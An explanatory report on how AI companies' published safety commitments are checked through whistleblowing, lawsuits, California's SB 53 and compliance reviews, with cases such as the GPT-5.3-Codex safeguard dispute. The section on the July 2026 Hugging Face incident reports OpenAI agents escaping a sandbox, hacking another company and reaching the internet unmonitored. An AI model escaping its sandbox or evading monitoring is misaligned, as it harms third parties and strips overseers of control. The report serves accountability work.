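# Whistleblowing and outside enforcement of AI companies' published commitments

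## What AI companies have promised and who can hold them to it

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish commitments about how they will test those systems, protect them from theft, monitor them and decide when to release them. Some of these commitments are voluntary, and others are now required by law. In both cases, the company does most of the testing and keeps most of the records. Whistleblowing and outside enforcement are checks on what the company reports about itself. A person with inside access reports that the company is not doing what it promised, and a regulator, court, newspaper or campaign group acts on that report.

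The commitments that draw the most attention come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### Four kinds of commitment

Some promises are joint pledges to governments. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that they would test their systems for security risks before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Neither pledge carried a penalty for breaking it, and signatories report on their own progress. For example, in an update for the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) cited its internal rule that a model could stay in development only if its risk score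 after safeguards was "high" or lower.

That rule came from a safety framework, a document in which a company lists the model capabilities it treats as dangerous and the safeguards it will apply to models that have them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Staff test each new frontier model and send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework's central promise is not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

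OpenAI judges which safeguards are sufficient. It also reserves the right to lower them if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. A model with weaker safeguards than its predecessor therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its commitments. OpenAI calls the framework a "living document", and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August 2026, after a model called Astra came near the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

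Companies also promise to publish a report on each major model's tests, risks and safeguards, called a system card. OpenAI promises to release the scope of its testing, the results in each risk area and its reasons for deploying the model. That promise allows the company to redact or summarise the results where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property.

The broadest promises are founding missions. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. State attorneys general (the chief legal officers of US states, who can investigate and sue on the public's behalf) supervise charities and can insist that a charity serve its declared purpose, even one this general. Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, wrote to the company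 in September 2025 after reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT. They said that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). They had unusual leverage then because OpenAI was negotiating with them over its plan to restructure.

### What gives a promise force

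At first, only concern for its reputation holds a company to a voluntary promise. The consequences of breaking one depend on how customers, staff, investors and the press react, and may be very small. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades are not a neutral measure. Still, all four companies loosened the promise that would have been hardest to keep and went on building frontier models.

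US consumer protection statutes are a firmer check because they forbid businesses to deceive the public, and they cover voluntary statements as well as advertising. If a company says it monitors its models in testing and does not, a regulator can bring a deception claim even if no law requires monitoring. Bonta took this route in November 2026 when he sued OpenAI, calling its safety and security promises deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

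A deception claim can be brought only after a company has misled the public, and it requires proof of both what the company told the public and what it did. It also doesn't help against a company that promised little. This may lead company lawyers to prefer vaguer promises, because it is harder to prove that those were broken.

Statutes can address part of this problem by requiring a company to publish a safety document and follow it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does this.

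### The core duties of SB 53

The law took effect in January 2026. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the testing organisation METR, set out whom it covers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. For them the core runs as follows:

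1. **Publish a framework.** The company must post on its website a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, involves third parties and secures its model weights (the files that contain a trained model). The risks include weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, AI systems that commit serious crimes on their own, and AI systems that evade their developers' control.
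2. **Follow it.** The statute requires the company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the document. Departing from it is a violation in itself, whether or not anyone comes to harm.
3. **Make no false statement about it.** The company may not materially mislead the public about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with its own framework. The law excuses a statement that was reasonable and in good faith.

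A violation can cost up to $1 million, and the law also shields some employees who report one.

California's legislature told companies which topics their safety standards must cover but left most of the content to them, so a company can comply by setting a low standard and meeting it. But the law does bind companies to their own standards, which they could previously treat as statements of good intentions.

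It therefore matters which document a company names as its framework under SB 53, the Californian law. For OpenAI, that is the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document it published in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The company describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". SB 53's duty to comply probably doesn't directly cover a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which would leave reputational pressure and the rules against misleading statements to enforce it.

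The European Union regulates the content of companies' safety commitments more closely than California does. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, agree to assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, and the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. Meta declined to sign and has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Code has applied since August 2025, and the European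 Commission gained the power to enforce the rules a year later. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Why insiders matter

All of these rules depend on someone being able to compare what a company promised with what it does, and the public mostly cannot. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended whistleblower protection, outside testing and public reporting as ways to get information out.

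The evidence of whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework stays largely inside the company. Under the framework, staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on how the company will contain it. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, and the company keeps a record of the group's reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive material, while everyone else gets the system card. If the group advised against a release and the leadership overruled it, the decision might not be a breach, because the framework allows it, but an outsider could not tell from the system card that the question had come up. SB 53 helps only partly, because it requires large developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

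A whistleblower is a person with inside access who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Contractors and outside testers can be whistleblowers as well as employees, since they may see the same records. A whistleblower's report is a protected disclosure if a law covers it, which depends on its content, who makes it and who receives it. For example, a law may protect an engineer who sends a memo to an attorney general but not one who sends the same memo to a journalist.

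The law protects the person from retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm because of the disclosure. The European Code's list also includes negative evaluations and a hostile work environment, along with termination and legal action. A coalition of state attorneys general raised the risk of retaliation unprompted when they wrote to OpenAI about the security breach of July 2026. They told the company to preserve its records and to ensure that staff who reported unlawful or harmful conduct did not suffer for it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

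### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each one. They were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet. They got out and, while looking for answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

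According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in began on 11 July, and the agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. California Attorney General Bonta writes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log and found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

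Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had detected the intrusion itself and did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, running on the released model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company describes its own security alert on 19 July, which its investigators connected to Hugging Face a day later. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

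Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring. OpenAI has conceded many of the facts, but not the charge of deception. It acknowledged that its systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", and estimated that its current ones would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also acknowledged that an internal team had noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the company's response that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the state is singling it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

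This case became public without a whistleblower, because the agents broke into another company that had its own logs and chose to disclose the break-in. KQED found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has since admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted correspondence. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If he is right about the subpoenas, even a state with the power to issue them has struggled to get the full record, which some OpenAI employees presumably have.

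### From evidence to consequence

Holding a company to a promise takes four things: evidence that the company departed from its published text, disclosure of that evidence to someone outside the decision, a body with power to act on it, and a consequence the company would rather avoid. If any of these is missing, the process stops. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May had evidence, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed. By November the Hugging Face case had reached a body with power to act. Bonta has asked the court to order changes to how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

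## Establishing that a commitment has been broken

When critics accuse an AI company of breaking a promise, the company often replies that they have misread it. Both sides may be sincere, because companies word many commitments loosely and keep much of the evidence private. An accusation is easier to judge if the accuser takes four steps:

1. Find the wording that was in force on the day of the conduct, and keep a dated copy, since companies revise these documents and sometimes take old ones down.
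2. Rewrite the wording as a condition that the company either met or failed, such as "if a model reaches this level, that safeguard must be in place before release".
3. Collect evidence on each part of the condition, beginning with what the company itself has published.
4. Classify the result. The company kept the commitment if it met the condition and broke it if it did not. The result is ambiguous if two reasonable readings of the text give different answers. The company withdrew the commitment if it removed the promise before the conduct took place.

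If evidence on some part of the condition is missing, the accuser has shown only that nobody outside the company knows the answer.

Whether a release broke a commitment can depend on its date, because companies revise their commitments. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed deployment only of models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The April 2025 version has no "medium" level and permits the release of a model with High capability once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI explained the change by calling the practice of re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". A complaint that a 2026 release violated the beta version would rely on a commitment OpenAI had already withdrawn.

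### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that can work through long tasks. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level. The group argued that, if so, OpenAI had also violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported both the allegation and the company's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

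The text in force was the April 2025 version. A table in it lists, for each risk area, the capability threshold, the risk that follows and the safeguards that OpenAI will then apply. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse by customers. It also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of such a model. A misaligned model is one that works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving staff or disabling the systems that monitor it.

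Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests. In one of them, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model warranted a High rating but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. Although the rating was precautionary, OpenAI wrote that it activated the safeguards.

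OpenAI came close to conceding that its safeguards fell short. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only asynchronously, reviewing what a model did after the fact. The company acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in the way that a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require.

OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, that internal experts including the Safety Advisory Group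 had confirmed the result, and that the company was confident it complied with SB 53.

The text partly supports OpenAI. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table's risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy could get past sandboxes and monitoring. It is natural to read a safeguard as a response to the risk printed beside it. But the safeguards column has its own conditions, such as "for large-scale internal deployment", and long-range autonomy is not among them.

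An appendix to the framework is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists several claims that can satisfy the misalignment standard, and OpenAI must establish at least one of them for every plausible route to severe harm. One is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously, which OpenAI would show through evaluations. Under the appendix, a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, so it can't also be a reason the requirement never applied. OpenAI would therefore have to demonstrate that the model cannot act autonomously, whereas under its own reading it needs only to have no evidence that the model can.

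The system card supports only the weaker claim. OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy and that it lacked robust tests for it. Outside testers' results were mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work, while the security firm Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. The two ratings are also in some tension, because a model can qualify as High by automating whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, which is close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had said it could not rule this out.

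Other readers mostly side with the Midas Project. A forum post from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, interpreted the table the same way ten months before anyone had a stake in the question, though it hedged with "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, but the essay presents the case of the Midas Project, which made the accusation.

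OpenAI probably did break its framework. The ambiguity is a weak defence, particularly as the company announced its intended meaning only on the day of the release. A breach is not certain, however, because the framework does not define "large-scale" and OpenAI did not publish how widely its staff used the model. The company may also hold unpublished test results that would satisfy the appendix.

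A violation of SB 53 is harder to establish, because it depends on which document was OpenAI's framework under that law in February. OpenAI now says it is the Frontier Governance Framework, but it published that document in May. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI exposed itself to this accusation by rating the model cautiously. If it had waited for definitive evidence of High capability, its safeguards would not have come into question. An outsider who checks only whether safeguards match ratings will therefore miss a company that avoids the required safeguards by rating its models too low.

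The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. Several critics went further, saying the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, put the question to OpenAI, which did not answer directly but said it was conducting a thorough review.

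This second accusation is weaker than the first. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened real-world systems. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models met the threshold, but acknowledged that the flaws they used may not have been severe enough. The other route requires a model to carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. This fits the incident better, but whether it applies depends on how novel the attack was and how well defended Hugging Face was. The public facts leave it unclear whether the models reached Critical.

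### Scoring many promises at once

Researchers have also tried to score whole sets of commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the pledges that sixteen companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

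The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year later than the first group. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits their company scores.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a pledge, so the study does not show that the companies broke 47% of their promises. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and a company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no such models. Meta earned the point for protecting children through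 its partnerships with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study best measures what share of the pledges an outsider can verify, which is about half.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what the companies had promised, grading twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that this benchmark is demanding for a young industry. But they calculated that a company which adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not only the result of unattainable standards.

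These scores rate documents, not conduct, so a company with a low score could still follow its framework perfectly. The scores are still relevant to whether anyone can prove a breach. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions such as pausing development. A promise worded that way sets no condition that the company could fail to meet.

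The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines judgements of companies' documents and conduct in a single grade. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grade may embarrass a company, but it does not show which promise, if any, the company broke or how. Trackers that follow one commitment at a time are more useful for this. The Midas Project runs one for the pledges companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 and another, Watchtower, for changes to and violations of safety policies.

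### Late and missing documents

The easiest breach to establish is a company's failure to publish a document it promised. Sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only twelve companies had published one, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the twenty had not.

Lateness is more open to argument, because a company can publish something thin on time. xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, which Gallagher counts as six months late. In that version, xAI made an unusually precise promise not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher writes that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

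xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Unless the framework contains such an exception, and the reply as Gallagher reports it does not cite one, this is a clearer breach than OpenAI's, because the promise was a number and the result was on the wrong side of it. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported it as a breach in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. The law was not yet in force, and the Seoul pledge carried no penalty. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

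Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, describing this first release as experimental, and published a card about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google answered that it was meeting its commitments. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a release. If thousands of people can use an "experimental" model, the risks that a card should describe are already present, but a promise to publish a card "at release" may leave it unclear whether an experimental release counts.

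A similar case in February 2026 shows that a company may have run a test even if it hasn't published a document describing it. Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, then said that Google had conducted additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model. If Google did run the additional evaluations before launch, it kept its promise to evaluate, but the only evidence outsiders have is the company's statement.

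### Revision and breach

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability and the required safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped that core commitment, according to Gallagher.

This was a withdrawal. To show a breach, a critic would need to show that Anthropic did something the old version forbade while it was still in force, or ignored a rule for amending the policy. Gallagher alleges neither. But a revision can conflict with a promise made elsewhere. If version 3.0 allows Anthropic to continue with a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds, the company may have followed its own policy and still departed from the Seoul pledge.

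Anthropic openly defended the change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Chief scientist Jared Kaplan argued that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky's concern is serious and applies to any strict commitment, because the more burdensome the consequences of crossing a threshold, the stronger a company's motive to find that no model has crossed it. But a commitment to pause does little to bind a company that drops it as the threshold approaches.

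SB 53 does not prevent this sort of retreat, because companies choose which document it binds them to. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. On this account, even before Anthropic dropped the pause, the law held it only to vague promises, while its more detailed ones were voluntary.

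Readers can judge a revision more fairly if the company records what it changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker with no clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell reasonable adaptation from retreat without change logs. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of any material update, which lets outsiders see a retreat, but only after it has happened.

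### How a third-party compliance review would work

An independent reviewer with access to internal records could settle many of these disputes. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such reviews could work. The reviewer assesses only whether the company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. When the paper was written, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

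The first step is to translate promises into controls, specific practices that a reviewer can find present or absent. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case, the structured argument that a model is acceptably safe, accurate after release. The controls might be that two named employees monitor the safety case, staff review the threats every quarter, and the team meets after each new release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each promise and records any deviations.

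The value of a review's result depends on what the reviewer sees. Organisation charts and board minutes can establish that a safety committee exists. Checking whether the committee did its job requires internal reports, approval emails and interviews with staff, and checking claims about a model requires test results and system logs. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm, which knows how to conduct reviews, with a specialist in testing AI models. In their more ambitious version, the review is annual, and the company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. In the minimal version, the company announces only that a review occurred and delays nothing.

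The company pays the reviewer, who may pass it too easily to keep a large client. Staff may withhold information from the reviewer because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching confidentiality agreements or stand to gain financially from a launch. The access a review requires is also a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe how an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach the banking data of Capital One's customers.

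Vague promises are probably the largest obstacle to establishing that a company has broken a commitment. A reviewer at OpenAI in February 2026 could have checked how widely staff used GPT-5.3-Codex and what the autonomy tests showed, but would still have had to decide what the table meant. Under the scheme that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company or a firm it hires writes the controls before the review begins, so the controls could include the company's preferred reading. Gallagher adds that a reviewer would probably pass Anthropic on its compliance framework because the framework is so easy to satisfy.

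### What outsiders cannot see

Without such a review, outsiders rely on what companies choose to release. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its system card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details it considers unsuitable for disclosure. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But companies also withhold facts that would not help an attacker, such as roughly how many employees were using GPT-5.3-Codex when OpenAI decided that the misalignment safeguards did not apply.

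Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to check, because companies usually publish a model's system card at launch. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might get around the company's oversight. An outsider may not know that such a model exists, let alone which safeguards it has.

Employees are better placed than outsiders to tell whether a commitment has been broken, and under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework any of them can report a suspected violation. OpenAI promises to track and investigate those reports and to correct violations that it substantiates, but it does not promise to publish its findings.

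## Raising a concern inside the company

Most employees who suspect that their company has broken a commitment tell someone at work before they tell anyone outside. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays awards for tips that lead to successful enforcement, and about three-quarters of recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally, according to its data. All of them eventually went to the government, so the figure doesn't measure how often an internal report fixes the problem.

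### The available routes

Employees can usually raise a concern most quickly with their manager or project team, who already understand the system in question. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) recommends ordinary discussion first, on the grounds that judging a safety concern is a "high context endeavor". This is reasonable for most disagreements, but it works badly if the manager made the decision or has a launch date to meet.

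A compliance team is separate from the project and keeps a record, which makes a report harder to lose. Human resources and legal departments also take reports, but a company's lawyers represent the company. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels for this reason, especially if the legal department runs them. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies and campaigns for better reporting channels.

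An anonymous line helps a person who fears retaliation, and some lines let the investigator exchange messages with the person reporting without learning who they are. The content of a report can still identify its author. If only four people knew that a test ran without monitoring, their managers could narrow the source to those four without any metadata.

Safety committees, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, have the expertise to judge a technical concern and some influence over the release, though they may have approved the decision at issue. The board can overrule the chief executive, but it relies on management for most of its information. Under OpenAI's policy, the compliance team, not the employee who escalates a safety concern, decides whether it goes to either body.

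Many companies also lack an internal audit team with a clear role in safety. Of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, seven scored 0% on internal audit. Some of those companies may have auditors that their frameworks don't mention. If a company has no internal auditors, a report about a safety decision may go straight back to the people who made that decision.

### What SB 53 requires

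The California Legislature's *SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* now requires a large frontier developer to provide an internal process through which a "covered employee" can report anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the information shows either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act.

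Covered employees are, broadly, those responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main duties that come with the channel:

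- The company must update the reporter every month on the investigation and on any action it has taken.
- It must give its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter.
- It must tell employees about their rights in writing every year and have them acknowledge the notice.

The quarterly summary is probably the most valuable of these duties, because directors who receive it can't easily claim later that nobody told them. But the duties mostly govern who hears about a report, so a company could update the whistleblower every month, brief its board every quarter and still change nothing.

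The duties also seem to apply only to reports made through the official process, so an employee who emails an executive may not trigger the updates or the briefing. The grounds for reporting are narrow too. The Preparedness Framework is probably not OpenAI's framework under SB 53, so an employee who sees a breach of it might have to argue that the breach creates a specific and substantial danger. That is much harder than arguing that the company broke a commitment.

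### The campaign to publish policies

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that the company did so after a damaging public row over its non-disclosure agreements, and raises the question of how much of the policy was public relations.

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign, Publish Your Policies, to get other companies to follow. More than 35 organisations and individuals have signed it. They ask companies to publish first their policies and then evidence of how well the systems work, including what happens to the reports. AIWI argues that a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets and that employees can't compare protections unless they can read them. The first request seems hard to object to, but the second is more useful because a good policy is easy to write.

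Companies have been slow to publish their whistleblowing policies. In a November 2025 company survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to its public policy, xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. The institute's companion record, *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), includes a code of ethics in which Alibaba tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. In January 2026, AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having no published policy.

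Anthropic had by then released a policy covering only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI points out that this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, since documents that are not yet public cover other kinds of misconduct. Reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service that staff, research partners and evaluation organisations all seem able to use. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two further channels, an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for safety concerns.

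An Anthropic employee described on a public forum how they would make a report. They had forgotten the name of the internal link but found it by searching, and it led to a two-page policy with a link to the reporting service. Because the link to the service is public, staff can report from a personal device or after leaving the company. This is one person's experience, but it is better evidence of how easily staff can reach the service than the policy's text.

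A weakness of Anthropic's anonymous channel is that it covers violations of the scaling policy, which the company can rewrite. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause, so continuing to develop a model without the required safeguards was no longer a reportable breach of that commitment.

### OpenAI's policy in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI replaced its policy in January 2026. The first version, from OpenAI (2024), ran to three pages and the new one runs to thirteen.

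| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main routes | Manager, HR, Legal, anonymous Integrity Line | The same, with Compliance running the Integrity Line and coordinating reviews |
| Disagreement with a safety decision | Goes to the team responsible for the subject | Compliance reviews it with experts and may escalate it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee |
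| Reply to the reporter | Case by case | For misconduct, acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days; for safety concerns, notice when the review ends |
| Anonymity | Staff must not try to find out who made an anonymous report | OpenAI says it cannot identify reporters from the line's metadata; the explicit ban is gone |

The new version is better in most respects. In 2024 an OpenAI employee who objected to a launch could expect the objection to reach the team in charge of it. Now a separate team tracks such objections, and OpenAI names "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern that staff should raise.

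But OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. The deadlines in the table are targets only for misconduct reports. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is "not considered a formal investigation". The team may conclude that the matter is a business decision that the right people are already making.

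The category an employee chooses therefore affects how the company handles the report. OpenAI counts an *intentional* violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so a report that alleges intent should get an investigator and a deadline. An employee who knows only that a required safeguard is missing will rarely know whether anyone intended it, so their report may end up on the slower track. That track also fits poorly with OpenAI's promise in its Preparedness Framework to investigate reported violations.

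AIWI called the 2026 version the most comprehensive policy published by any frontier developer. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI counts the new deadlines among the main improvements, but that is too generous because the deadlines don't apply to safety concerns.

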